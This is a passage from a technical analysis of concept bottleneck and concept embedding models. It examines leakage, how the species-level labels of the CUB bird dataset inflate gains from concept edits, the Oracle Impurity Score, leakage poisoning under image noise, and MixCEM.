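With LIME, the invented feature ranked as the most important for every held-out defendant, even though the combined system gave the same answer as the race-based rule on every real record. With SHAP, race no longer ranked first for 84% of defendants, and the system agreed with the race-based rule on 91% of real records. The attack failed when the random forest could not separate real records from altered ones well enough. It worked easily on LIME once the forest's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1,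 was above 0.8.

An edited bottleneck can be just as easy to recognise, because edits to a scalar CBM always insert one of two fixed values. A nonlinear label predictor, such as the small multi-layer network that Koh and colleagues used for x-rays, could learn to treat these values differently from ordinary estimates. A linear predictor cannot apply a separate rule to edited values, but Model B does not need one, because its edits are five times as large as its ordinary estimates.

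Both kinds of separation are harder when the estimates are confident, because edited and ordinary passes then look similar. The attack on LIME and SHAP failed under the corresponding condition.

The analogy is limited because Slack and colleagues set out to deceive, whereas nobody designs a CEM to hide how it makes ordinary predictions. Ordinary training may never produce such a sharp division. One could still arise unintentionally, because the losses reward accuracy with and without edits but do not require the model to reach its answer in the same way in both cases.

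### Gains and the room for improvement

Even among models that rely on their concepts, gains are hard to compare, because a model that starts with low accuracy has more room to improve. A model that depends entirely on its concepts would gain nothing if its concept predictions were already perfect, because corrections would leave their values unchanged, but it could have a very large gain if it guessed its concepts at random.

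The next table returns to the results of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues on complete CUB. The last column, calculated here from their figures, is the gain divided by the model's error rate without edits.

| Model | No edits | All concepts correct | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 60.25% | 98.97% | 38.7 points | 97% |
| IntCEM | 78.03% | 99.90% | 21.9 points | over 99% |
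| Joint CBM, sigmoid | 74.95% | 96.42% | 21.5 points | 86% |
| CEM | 79.00% | 96.75% | 17.8 points | 85% |
| Joint CBM, logits | 78.16% | 95.03% | 16.9 points | 77% |

IntCEM and the joint sigmoid CBM have almost the same gain, but IntCEM makes far fewer errors once all concepts are correct. The sigmoid model matches IntCEM's gain mainly because it starts three points lower. The share of errors removed is therefore a fairer way to compare how well models follow edits.

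Training choices can also increase the gain by lowering a model's accuracy before intervention. On incomplete CUB, raising the weight of IntCEM's rollout loss from 1 to 5 lowered that accuracy from 74.70% to 70.39%. If accuracy after intervention had stayed the same, the gain would have grown by 4.31 points.

Even adjusted for the starting point, the gain does not test reliance. Correct edits remove all of the errors in both Model A and Model B, so both score 100% on the adjusted measure. The area under the intervention curve has a similar limit. It ranks Model A above Model B because Model A starts higher. If Model B had a shortcut that was right 95% of the time, it would start higher and rank above Model A.

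### Concept labels that identify the species

The way researchers prepared CUB's concept labels also inflates accuracy after edits. The original annotations describe individual photographs, but Koh and colleagues found them noisy and replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow receives the label "black wing". In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) used the same procedure, which left 112 of the original 312 attributes.

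After the vote, each species has its own fixed list of concept values. Correcting all 112 values therefore gives the label predictor something close to the name of the species. Correcting only some of them can also reveal a lot, since eight well-chosen yes-or-no answers would in principle be enough to distinguish 200 species.

The consequence is stronger for a scalar CBM without extra units. The label predictor of an independent CBM is trained on thousands of examples, but these contain only 200 different lists of concept values. When a program corrects every concept of a test photograph, the label predictor receives one of the same 200 lists, even though the photograph is new. High accuracy then mainly shows that the predictor has learned which list belongs to which species. The input to a CEM's label predictor still varies between photographs, because the CEM's vectors do, but the corrected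 values identify the species just as clearly.

Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels matched the original ones for about 82% of all photograph-concept pairs, and for about 84% when the annotators were certain. Some disagreements come from hidden body parts or from variation within a species, such as differences between males and females. Others are mistakes, since only one online worker annotated each photograph.

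Saralajew and colleagues also trained three kinds of classifier to predict the species from the original annotations alone. The best reached 37.5% accuracy. Because the annotations are noisy, they do not treat this as a strict upper limit. But models reach 95% to 100% on complete CUB when every voted concept is correct, so much of that accuracy must come from the vote.

Shin and colleagues found that correcting every concept reduced the error to zero on CUB. On SkinCon, a set of skin disease images with concepts annotated by experts, the error stayed at around 29%. Causes other than the vote, including missing concepts, could explain this difference. In their synthetic data, full correction left an error of about 13% when half of the concepts were hidden, and zero when none were. But when they compared CUB models trained with and without the vote, the vote greatly improved accuracy under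 edits.

A person who corrects concepts to match a photograph will sometimes disagree with the voted label. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that models could classify the white ones correctly when they predicted black underparts. Changing the value to white, as a careful birdwatcher would, could make the model misclassify the bird.

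Hidden body parts cause a similar problem. Shin and colleagues started with photographs for which a model had predicted every voted concept correctly, then set the concepts of invisible parts to zero, a common practice at the time. The error rose to more than seven times its original value. Koh and colleagues had corrected only visible concepts, but they still called their CUB results "optimistic" because the tests assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same concept values.

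## Evidence on what the training changes in ordinary predictions

Published measurements are mixed on how far real models follow edits without relying on their concepts. Models trained on edits still use information that no edit changes, but the training also alters the weights and units that produce ordinary predictions.

### What the leakage scores measure

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) introduced the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), which measures how much one concept's representation reveals about the other concepts. For every pair of concepts i and j, a classifier learns to predict the true value of j from the representation of i, and its AUC goes into a table with k rows and k columns. A second table uses the true value of i in place of its representation. This allows for concepts that occur together, since a black wing already makes a black back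 more likely. The score compares the two tables:

$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\lVert \pi(\hat{C},C) - \pi(C,C)\big\rVert_F$$

Here π(Ĉ, C) is the table from the representations, π(C, C) is the table from the true values, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is twice the root-mean-square difference between matching entries. If the true wing colour predicts back colour with an AUC of 0.70 and the wing's vector predicts it with an AUC of 0.90, that entry differs by 0.20. If every entry differed by 0.20, the score would be 40%.

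Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues computed the OIS for their jointly trained models. The last column, calculated from their accuracy tables, shows how many points more accurate IntCEM is than the CEM when every concept is correct.

| Task | Joint CBM, sigmoid | Joint CBM, logits | CEM | IntCEM | IntCEM's lead, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add | 13.14% | 20.96% | 28.25% | 30.97% | 2.8 |
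| Incomplete MNIST-Add | 13.28% | 26.12% | 34.09% | 36.73% | 3.5 |
| Complete CUB | 21.01% | 41.66% | 42.54% | 45.86% | 3.2 |
| Incomplete CUB | 27.81% | 30.32% | 42.13% | 38.79% | 5.1 |
| CelebA | 29.65% | 24.11% | 40.63% | 50.87% | 21.9 |

IntCEM leaks more than the CEM on every task except incomplete CUB, but most of the gaps are small. On complete CUB, for example, the typical AUC difference is about 0.23 for IntCEM and 0.21 for the CEM. The increase is larger on CelebA, although the scores there vary by four or five points between training runs.

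In what they call a preliminary study, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made this comparison to test whether leaked information, which survives an edit to a concept vector, helps IntCEM respond to corrections. The idea fits CelebA well, where both the increase in leakage and IntCEM's lead are largest, but not incomplete CUB, where IntCEM leaks less and still leads by five points.

The OIS is also a poor test of this hypothesis because it does not measure information about unannotated attributes. Such information would help once every annotated concept is correct, while extra copies of the annotated concepts would add nothing. Parisini and colleagues criticise the score for this failure to measure leakage about the task. They also found that it can be above zero for models whose strictly binary concept values cannot leak, and that it changes between evaluations of the same model.

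*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports another limitation of the OIS. A concept prediction should depend only on the relevant part of the image, such as the wing for wing colour. On a synthetic dataset with two objects per image, the OIS did not distinguish models that met this requirement from models that violated it. The score compares predictions with true concept values, so it cannot detect when a correct prediction relies on an irrelevant part of the image.

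The copies that the OIS does detect could affect ordinary predictions. If the tail's vector also encodes wing colour, the label predictor can use that copy, and correcting the wing leaves it in place. A high score shows that such copies exist in the bottleneck, but not that the label predictor uses them. Using their own measures, Parisini and colleagues found substantial leakage in CEMs at every setting they tried. They link one kind of leakage to training on edits, though they found it on only one of three datasets.

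### Accuracy that the concepts alone do not explain

Incomplete concept sets give more direct evidence, because one can compare a model's accuracy with that of other models given only the true concepts. The independent CBM provides this comparison, since its label predictor receives only the concept values. The first row of the table shows AUC, and the others show accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Independent CBM, all correct | CEM, all correct | IntCEM, no edits | IntCEM, all correct |
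|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete MNIST-Add | 89.36 | 91.53 | 89.43 | 94.99 |
| Incomplete CUB | 69.54 | 91.47 | 74.70 | 96.52 |
| CelebA | 29.43 | 48.10 | 38.09 | 70.02 |

Given the same true concepts, IntCEM is 27 points more accurate than the independent CBM on incomplete CUB and 41 points more accurate on CelebA. IntCEM's vectors must be supplying much information beyond the concepts, unless the independent CBM uses the concepts very poorly.

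On incomplete CUB, the independent CBM leaves some of the available information unused. A joint sigmoid CBM receives the same 22 values once every concept is correct, and it reaches 76.72%, so 69.54% is not the ceiling for the concepts alone. IntCEM's ordinary accuracy of 74.70% is below the joint model's accuracy with true concepts, so it does not by itself prove that IntCEM's ordinary predictions use other information. The 96.52% is much harder to explain without such information.

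For CelebA one can estimate the ceiling. Knowing the six annotated attributes exactly still leaves four possible classes, because two of the attributes that define the classes are missing. If the two missing attributes are balanced, and independent of each other and of the six, all four classes are equally likely and the best guess is right 25% of the time. More generally, the ceiling is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_1,\dots,a_6}\Big[\max_{a_7,a_8} P(a_7,a_8 \mid a_1,\dots,a_6)\Big],$$

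the probability of the likeliest remaining class, averaged over the combinations of known attributes. Slight imbalance raises it a little. If each missing attribute had a 54–46 split, always guessing the commoner value of both would be right 29% of the time, close to the independent CBM's result.

Correlations between attributes could raise the ceiling much further. If lipstick were among the six attributes and heavy make-up among the missing two, lipstick would be a strong clue to heavy make-up. A model that could predict each missing attribute with 84% accuracy from the other six would reach about 70%. The assumptions behind the 25% are also rough, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe the 256 classes as highly imbalanced. None of their four scalar CBMs, though, averaged more than about 31% with all six values correct.

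IntCEM's 70.02% means that it gets both missing attributes right on at least 70% of the test photographs. Without edits it scores 38.09%, so it gets both right on at least 38%, which is also more than any scalar model achieved with perfect concept values. Ordinary predictions on CelebA therefore probably use information beyond the six concepts too.

IntCEM and the CEM have the same architecture and the same six annotations, but with all concepts correct, IntCEM is 22 points more accurate. This gap can come only from what the models' vectors contain besides the concept values and from how well their label predictors use it. Training on edits has apparently made IntCEM better at using information that corrections cannot supply. The concepts still matter, since correcting them raises IntCEM's accuracy by 32 points.

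### Raising the weight on the request policy

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also varied the weight of the rollout loss, which trains IntCEM to select useful corrections. On complete CUB, with weights from 0 to 10, ordinary accuracy and concept AUC both tended to fall as the weight rose, although accuracy stayed competitive until the weight reached 10. Their main experiments used three of these weights on all five tasks. Each table cell gives the ordinary task score, followed by the mean concept AUC.

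| Task | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add | 92.05 / 85.03 | 92.07 / 85.26 | 90.74 / 80.81 |
| Incomplete MNIST-Add | 89.63 / 87.36 | 89.43 / 87.13 | 89.41 / 87.07 |
| Complete CUB | 77.79 / 93.39 | 78.03 / 92.51 | 76.20 / 89.63 |
| Incomplete CUB | 74.66 / 94.50 | 74.70 / 94.42 | 70.39 / 92.70 |
| CelebA | 30.66 / 85.35 | 32.89 / 86.46 | 38.09 / 88.25 |

One suggestion is that a higher weight gives the model more incentive to depend on interventions and less to avoid mistakes when nobody intervenes. If so, training on interventions can make ordinary predictions worse.

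A more mundane explanation is that the encoder may be learning to support the policy and predicting concepts less accurately as a result. The rollout loss trains the policy to imitate Skyline and does not reward the label predictor for being accurate after an edit. Because the policy reads the same bottleneck as the label predictor, the gradient of this loss also reaches the encoder. On CUB, a rollout weight of 10 is twice the concept loss's weight of 5.

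On CelebA, both scores rise with the weight, which counts against the hypothesis in its general form. The ablation therefore does not establish that the model comes to depend on help, but it does show that a change made to improve the response to corrections can considerably improve or worsen ordinary predictions.

Another result from the ablation is more relevant to reliance. On complete CUB, IntCEM overtook the CEM within five corrections at every setting, even when the *concept* loss was weighted at zero. IntCEM used its own request policy, and the CEM used CooP, the strongest policy for CEMs in the paper's tests. A model can evidently learn to respond well to corrected concepts without a loss that trains it to predict them.

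### Concepts that emerge without a concept loss

Espinosa Zarlenga extended this to a network that has no concept loss and was not designed as a concept model. He assigned one neuron in its second-to-last layer to each of the 22 concepts in incomplete CUB and left the other 500 unassigned. He trained the network with the ordinary task loss and L_int, replacing the 22 neurons' values with the true concept values on the corrected pass.

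The network learned to respond to edits, as expected. Even without edits, each neuron's value had come to indicate its assigned concept, with a mean ROC-AUC of 80.79%. One would expect about 50% without L_int, because nothing else ties a particular neuron to a particular concept. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that he and his colleagues had seen the same kind of alignment in 2025 with a stricter variant of L_int.

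The losses explain how this can happen. L_int sends no gradient into an overwritten neuron, so the neuron's incoming weights learn only from the ordinary task loss. For a linear label predictor, the gradient of that loss with respect to neuron i is

$$\frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial h_i} = \sum_y \big(\hat{y}_y - \mathbb{1}[y = y^*]\big)\,w_{y,i},$$

where hᵢ is the neuron's value, ŷ_y is the predicted probability of species y, y* is the true species, and w_{y,i} is the weight from the neuron to species y.

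Suppose there are only two species, ravens and gulls, and the neuron stands for "black wing". Training on the corrected passes has given the label predictor a weight of 2 for ravens and −2 for gulls. The network gives a photograph a 60% probability of being a raven. If it is a raven, the loss gradient at the neuron is −0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = −1.6, and the update raises the neuron's value. If it is a gull, the gradient is 0.6 × 2 − 0.6 × (−2) = 2.4, and the update lowers it. Over many photographs, the neuron's value becomes high for birds with black wings, although the network never received a loss for predicting wing colour.

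This is the best evidence that training on edits affects ordinary computation. The neurons could learn their concepts only because the label predictor used their values in unedited passes. Training with L_int on corrected inputs shaped the weights that then guided what those neurons computed from the photograph.

The result does not show how much the neurons contribute to the final label, because the other 500 neurons also feed the label predictor. It also does not show that the neuron for "black wing" detects the colour of the wing. CUB's concept labels are set per species, so a neuron that recognises the species labelled as having black wings would score just as well. The AUC of 80.79% is also well below the 93.65% of the hybrid CBM, which was trained with a concept loss. People could correct this network effectively, but its concept values would be a poor guide to what needs correcting.

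### Shared large weights and hidden small ones

The overlap in largest weights also suggests that the training changes ordinary computation. L_int raised the average number of top-five units per species shared by Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid and independent CBMs from 2.01 to 4.31. Two independent CBMs shared a similar number, 4.45.

Five units drawn at random from the hybrid's 522 would share an average of about 0.05 units with the independent CBM's list. Even the hybrid without L_int shares far more than this, so ordinary joint training already gives some concepts unusually large weights. The result also does not depend on using lists of five units. Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the comparison with lists of many lengths, and the overlaps stayed close until the lists were so long that random ones would match too.

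He takes the overlap as a strong indication that the hybrid uses concepts much as the independent CBM does. But their ordinary accuracies, 73.31% for the hybrid and 47.61% for the independent CBM, suggest a larger difference. This gap means that the two models give different labels to at least a quarter of the photographs. Their largest weights are nearly the same and their concept predictions are almost equally accurate, so something outside the lists has a large effect on the labels.

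The extra units may account for only part of that effect. In the 2023 experiments on incomplete CUB, joint training raised a sigmoid CBM's accuracy by about 15 points over independent training, without any extra units. If joint training contributes as much here, the extra units account for perhaps 11 of the hybrid's 26-point advantage. This estimate is rough because the two sets of experiments used different image networks.

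Together, the 500 small weights can matter as much as the five large ones, even if the extra units do not all raise or lower the score together. Suppose each of the five concepts has a weight of 1 and takes the values 0 and 1 equally often, independently of the others. Their combined contribution to a species' score then has a standard deviation of √5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.12. If the 500 extra units also vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.05, their combined contribution has the same standard deviation, √500 × 0.05 ≈ 1.12. None of these units would come near the top-five list. If the units all rise and fall together, a weight of about 0.002 each is enough to match the five concepts.

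Whether this happens in the trained hybrid depends on how much the extra units vary and how strongly they vary together, and a ranking of weights measures neither. The overlap study is good evidence that L_int makes the concepts *more* important in ordinary predictions, but it does not show that they outweigh the rest of the bottleneck.

### Is the concept route the simpler one?

Espinosa Zarlenga explains why L_int should work this way by appealing to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simpler solutions when several fit the data. He argues that reading a concept from the unit that an intervention edits is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

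He presents this as a hypothesis. Concepts emerge without a concept loss and the large weights overlap, which are both consistent with this, but neither experiment measures how simple the competing solutions are. The gradient calculation above also predicts that concepts emerge without a concept loss, and it doesn't rely on simplicity.

L_int directly discourages second copies of a concept, but this effect may weaken during training. Suppose an extra unit copies the model's estimate of wing colour. If that estimate is wrong, a correction changes the concept unit but not the copy, which then pushes the label prediction in the wrong direction and raises L_int. The copy does no harm when the estimate is right, so fewer corrected passes penalise it as the model's concept predictions on the training images become accurate.

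The argument also covers only information about the annotated concepts, such as wing colour. It does not cover an extra unit that recognises ravens by their overall shape. If the concept set is incomplete, benign leakage requires the extra units to hold information that the concepts leave out. Such a unit can then decide the label in an ordinary prediction, whatever the model predicted about the wing. Simplicity may even favour this route. In a dataset where gulls usually appear over water, recognising water may be easier than recognising the details of a wing.

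In one case, Espinosa Zarlenga directly constrained the extra units. In his experiments on SUN Attributes, a set of scene photographs with 717 classes and about 20 images per class, networks are at high risk of memorising the training images. For some of those models, he applied 75% dropout to the 100 extra units, leaving an average of 25 active in each training pass. He did this partly to push the label predictor towards the concepts. Unlike L_int, dropout limits the extra units in ordinary passes as well as corrected ones.

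### The defence of partial explanations

Espinosa Zarlenga would not regard the continued use of other information as a failure. He argues that objections to leakage often lack a measurable definition of interpretability and so cannot be tested. On common measures, his hybrid CBM looks as good as the independent CBM or better. It predicts concepts about equally well, responds more strongly to corrections, and gives its largest weights to nearly the same concepts.

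He concedes that these measures may not show whether a model reasons from concepts as an expert would, which he tried to test with the weight comparison. He also accepts two safety concerns about leakage, that it can severely weaken the response to edits when new data differ from the training data and that it can help a model exploit misleading correlations. He considers such shortcuts a legitimate concern but does not try to address them, because he sees them as a general problem of neural networks.

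He defends partial explanations as useful. Experts also explain their judgements incompletely. A birdwatcher, for example, may recognise a raven without being able to list every feature that identified it. People can still see a leaky model's concept predictions and correct them. When the concept set is incomplete, he sees no good reason to prefer a model without leakage, which he argues would explain no more and be much less accurate.

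Part of this reply conflates explaining why a bird is a raven with explaining why a model predicted a raven. An incomplete concept set cannot fully explain why the bird is a raven, whichever model one uses. But it can fully explain an independent CBM's prediction, because that model computes the label only from the displayed concept values. Anyone with those values and the label predictor's weights can reproduce the prediction exactly. The hybrid is more accurate, but reproducing its predictions also requires the values of its 500 extra units, which have no names.

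A partial explanation is also more useful when the reader knows how much of the prediction it explains. A doctor who sees "narrow joint space" beside a prediction of severe arthritis needs to know whether the model would have predicted the same grade without that finding. One can measure this reliance by counting how often the model's ordinary predicted labels change when the concept values change within their usual range. Concept accuracy, the model's response to being given true concept values, and a list of large weights do not measure this.

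## Tests that separate reliance from edit-following

Correct edits on familiar photographs cannot show whether a model relies on its concepts, because Models A and B in the worked example both reach 100% after them. A better test needs conditions under which the two kinds of model behave differently. Wrong edits and unfamiliar images only partly separate them. The most direct tests change concept values within the range the model itself produces.

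### Wrong edits

In this test, an experimenter sets concepts to the opposite of their true values and measures how far accuracy falls. In 2022 Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran it on complete CUB and CelebA with randomly chosen concepts. CEMs trained with RandInt lost little accuracy after a few errors but more as errors accumulated. In CBMs with scalar concepts, even a few errors lowered accuracy noticeably, while the accuracy of hybrid CBMs hardly changed. They suggested that even the wrong one of a CEM's two vectors for a concept carries information about the label, so the label predictor can partly make up for the mistake.

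A year later, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expected IntCEMs to lose this tolerance, because every edit in IntCEM training is correct and the loss therefore rewards the model for following edits. As expected, accuracy on complete CUB, incomplete CUB and CelebA dropped drastically after only a handful of wrong edits. It dropped further when the learned policy chose the concepts. That policy aims to choose concepts whose correction would change the prediction most, so wrong edits to them are especially damaging.

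These drops show that IntCEMs follow edits, but a model can follow edits whether or not it relies on its own estimates. Wrong edits reduce both Model A and Model B to 0%.

A label that stays the same after a wrong edit is more informative, for a reason neither paper gives. With a linear label predictor, the difference between two species' scores changes linearly as a concept value goes from 0 to 1. If raven scores highest at both 0 and 1, it also scores highest at every value in between. So if a photograph keeps its label whether "black wing" is 0 or 1, no estimate of that concept between 0 and 1 could have changed the label while the other concepts stayed the same. Wrong edits can therefore rule out reliance on a concept for a given photograph, but they cannot establish it.

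The CEM's tolerance may therefore be less impressive than it looks, since the rest of the bottleneck may already determine many of its labels. But the rest of the bottleneck includes the other concepts, so an independent CBM with 112 overlapping concepts could also keep the same label after one wrong value because the other 111 outweigh it. An experimenter would have to change many concepts together to rule out reliance on the concepts as a whole.

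### The cost of obeying a mistaken user

After an edit, Model A's label is right exactly when the user is right. The model is 90% accurate alone, so edits from a user who judges the concept correctly 85% of the time lower its accuracy. The same user improves Model B, which is 80% accurate alone. Whether following edits helps therefore depends on how the user's accuracy compares with the model's. Intervention curves made with true values show only the case where the user is always right.

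Real users will often fall short of that, and on CUB even a careful birdwatcher would regularly disagree with the voted labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that their training makes a model more receptive to any edit, including a malicious one. They suggest adding a way to correct errors or taking the user's uncertainty into account.

One simple method is to combine the user's opinion with the model's instead of overwriting the model's. Suppose the model gives "large bill" a probability of 0.7, and a user who is right 80% of the time says the bill is small. If their errors are independent and the 0.7 is well calibrated, the odds of a large bill are 7:3 times 1:4, or 7:12, which gives a probability of about 0.37. A standard edit would set the probability to 0. Because the combined value is within the range of ordinary estimates, the user's opinion would have much effect only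 if the model relied on its concepts.

### Leakage poisoning

Unfamiliar images can show whether a model's predictions depend on information in the bottleneck besides the concept values. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to test photographs by setting up to 10% of the colour values to their maximum or minimum, then corrects the concepts as usual. The noise makes the concept predictions much worse, but those errors no longer matter once every concept has its true value. Any remaining difference in results between clean and noisy photographs must come from the other information in the bottleneck.

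The table gives accuracy in per cent when all concepts are correct, first on clean and then on noisy photographs. The animal photographs come from AwA2, with either all 85 attributes or only 9. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose MixCEM as a remedy. The last row shows a separate classifier that receives only the true concept values.

| Model | Complete CUB | Incomplete CUB | Complete AwA2 | Incomplete AwA2 |
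|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM, sigmoid | 97.98 / 97.98 | 79.58 / 79.58 | 99.49 / 99.49 | 69.63 / 69.63 |
| Hybrid CBM | 98.07 / 93.29 | 87.54 / 24.33 | 99.53 / 99.26 | 92.41 / 28.64 |
| CEM | 98.78 / 96.14 | 92.08 / 44.61 | 98.86 / 44.81 | 96.67 / 35.45 |
| IntCEM | 99.90 / 99.67 | 96.08 / 78.03 | 99.64 / 64.68 | 96.80 / 42.13 |
| MixCEM | 99.82 / 99.89 | 96.64 / 90.42 | 100.00 / 100.00 | 98.50 / 83.74 |
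| Concepts only | 100.00 | 87.56 | 100.00 | 76.35 |

The scalar CBM has the same accuracy on clean and noisy photographs because full correction replaces everything in its bottleneck with constants. The CEM does much worse on noisy ones. On complete AwA2, the true attributes identify the animal, yet the CEM gets more than half of the noisy photographs wrong even when all 85 attributes are set correctly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. Leaked information survives the edit and misleads the label predictor on unfamiliar images, although it helps on familiar ones.

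In a CEM, the failure could arise in two ways, because the network computes both vectors of every concept from the noisy photograph. The noise may distort the part of a vector that edits don't change, or it may distort the difference between the "present" and "absent" vectors, so that the edit itself conveys the wrong information. A hybrid CBM can fail only in the first way, because a corrected concept unit holds exactly 0 or 1. On incomplete CUB, the hybrid still loses 63 points to noise, all through its 50 extra units.

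Missing information alone cannot explain that loss, because a scalar CBM with no extra units gets 79.58% from the same 22 true values, while the hybrid gets 24.33%. The hybrid's extra units must often be overriding correct concepts. But on complete AwA2 the hybrid loses almost nothing, so the presence of an extra channel does not by itself determine how much influence it has.

IntCEM loses less accuracy to noise than the CEM on all four tasks. On incomplete CUB, IntCEM loses 18 points and the CEM loses 47. Both models use concept vectors and see edits in training, but IntCEM's training includes more edits. The smaller loss fits the earlier evidence that training on edits gives concepts more weight relative to leaked information. However, noise may also distort the two models' vectors to different degrees, which could explain part of the gap.

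However, the test measures only predictions after an edit, so a model could pass it without relying on its concepts when they are unedited. Suppose noise scrambles Model B's shortcut but leaves it at +1 or −1. An edit still outweighs the shortcut, so Model B remains 100% accurate after edits, even though its unedited predictions now follow a random shortcut. A model that relies on its concepts for clean photographs could also fail the test because noise pushed the leaked information far outside its usual range.

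Results on noisy photographs also show that the size of the gain reveals little. On clean complete CUB, correcting every concept raises IntCEM's accuracy from 73.33% to 99.90%, a gain of 27 points. With the same weights, accuracy on noisy photographs rises from 11.00% to 99.67%. The gain triples to 89 points because the encoder fails there, so accuracy starts much lower.

### How MixCEM limits the leak

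MixCEM, short for mixture of concept embeddings model, splits each concept vector into a constant part and a part that depends on the photograph. For concept i it learns two constant vectors, $\bar{c}_i^{+}$ and $\bar{c}_i^{-}$, which are the same for every image. It also computes two residual vectors, $r_i^{+}(x)$ and $r_i^{-}(x)$, from the image. The "present" and "absent" vectors are then

$$\hat{c}_i^{\pm} = \bar{c}_i^{\pm} + \big(1-H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\,r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

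Here H is the entropy of the predicted probability in bits, which is 1 at complete uncertainty and 0 at complete confidence. The residual therefore has 92% of its full strength when the model gives a concept a probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, 12% at 0.7 and none at 0.5. The design relies on the tendency of concept predictions to be more uncertain on unfamiliar images. An edit changes which vector the label predictor receives, but the strength of the residual still depends on the model's original uncertainty.

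The training loss adds a third term to the usual two:

$$\mathcal{L} = L_Y(f(\hat{c}),y) + \lambda L_C + \lambda_p L_Y(f(\bar{c}),y).$$

In the last term, $\bar{c}$ contains only the constant vectors, selected by the true concept values. This term is like the full-intervention loss L_int with all image-dependent information removed, so the label predictor can't use the leak, as it can under L_int, and must predict the label from the true concepts alone.

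MixCEM has three further safeguards. Training uses RandInt with the usual probability of 0.25. Training also sets residuals to zero at random, and at test time the model averages 50 predictions, made with different residuals set to zero. After training, a calibration step uses validation images to adjust the concept probabilities to better reflect the model's uncertainty, although the best model for CelebA did not use this step.

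The residual control could make some models rely more on their concepts. If it were applied to Model B, whose estimates are always 0.4 or 0.6, it would reduce the shortcut to 3% of its strength. The concept would then contribute ±0.4 to the score and the shortcut about ±0.03, so the label would follow the concept and ordinary accuracy would rise from 80% to 90%. But the control does little when the concept estimates are confident, so a leak that determines the label on a clear photograph would still do so.

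On noisy images, MixCEM keeps much more of its accuracy after edits than the CEM or IntCEM. On incomplete AwA2, with all concepts correct, it leads the CEM by 48 points and IntCEM by 42. It exceeds the concepts-only classifier there and on incomplete CUB, so it still gets useful information from the noisy image. But before edits, it classifies only 17.25% of noisy images correctly on complete CUB. None of the models in the table exceeds 21% on noisy images without edits.

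Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found the same pattern with other changes to the images, including blurring, rotation and lower resolution. In one test, they trained models to add handwritten digits and then replaced the digits with photographs of house numbers. The models had concept labels for only 5 of the 11 digits. With those five correct, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points above the CEM's and 7 above IntCEM's.

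The loss on constant vectors seems to account for much of MixCEM's response to edits. MixCEMs stayed highly responsive on incomplete CUB even without a concept loss, as long as the constant-vector loss remained. RandInt added less to MixCEM's response than it does to a CEM's. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added IntCEM's training sequences, the curves for randomly ordered edits hardly changed, although the learned policy chose better edits than random selection did.

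A person cannot correct a concept that the distortion has made unrecognisable, so the information it leaks may still do harm. Correcting every concept also doesn't always bring MixCEM back to its accuracy on clean images. On incomplete AwA2, it remains about 15 points lower.

### Gains without training on edits

The same experiments show how much a model can gain without being trained on edits. On clean photographs from complete CUB, correcting every concept raised the joint sigmoid CBM's accuracy from 70.97% to 97.98%, a gain of 27 points, which is as large as IntCEM's. The hybrid CBM gained 24 points on the same task and 15 points on incomplete CUB.

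The hybrid results are much better than those from 2022, probably in part because the newer hybrid had 50 extra units on CUB, down from 1,680. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues still describe hybrids as generally unsuitable for interventions, which fits the results on noisy images better than those on clean ones.

Other models trained without edits became less accurate when their concepts were corrected. On incomplete AwA2, correcting all nine concepts lowered the joint sigmoid CBM's accuracy from 76.28% to 69.63%. On incomplete CUB, the accuracy of a post-hoc CBM without a residual path fell from 48.88% to 29.29%, though its results varied widely between training runs.

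A gain is better evidence of reliance in these models than in IntCEMs, because no loss rewarded correct labels after an edit. But Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues still selected the models for label accuracy after edits. They chose settings such as the concept-loss weight and the number of extra units by the area under the intervention curve on validation images. Of several versions of a scalar CBM, they published the one that did best on this measure.

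### Accuracy above the concepts-only ceiling

The concepts-only classifier also allows a test that needs no edits. If a model's ordinary accuracy is higher than any classifier could achieve from the true concept values alone, its predictions must use other information. On incomplete AwA2, the concepts-only classifier reaches 76.35%. Without edits, the CEM reaches 90.12%, the hybrid CBM 89.39%, and IntCEM and MixCEM 88.65% each. For at least 12% of the photographs, these models get the label right with information that the nine true values do not contain.

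This is stronger evidence than the earlier CelebA comparison, which needed assumptions about how attributes occur together. It still does not show that the concepts are unused. A model could use "stripes" to narrow the choice to a few animals and use body shape to choose among them. Its labels would then depend on both.

The earlier comparison on incomplete CUB, where IntCEM led an independent CBM by 27 points when both had the true concepts, overstates IntCEM's advantage over what can be predicted from the concepts alone. The same concepts-only classifier, a small multi-layer network, reaches 87.56% accuracy from the 22 true concept values, compared with 69.54% for the independent CBM. In the 2025 experiments, IntCEM leads the concepts-only classifier by about 8.5 points.

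Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use the classifier to set a minimum standard, which they call bounded intervenability. After a person corrects some concepts, a model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows only those concepts, whatever the test images look like. The CEM fails this standard on noisy AwA2 photographs, where its accuracy is 44.81% with all 85 attributes correct, compared with 100% for the classifier.

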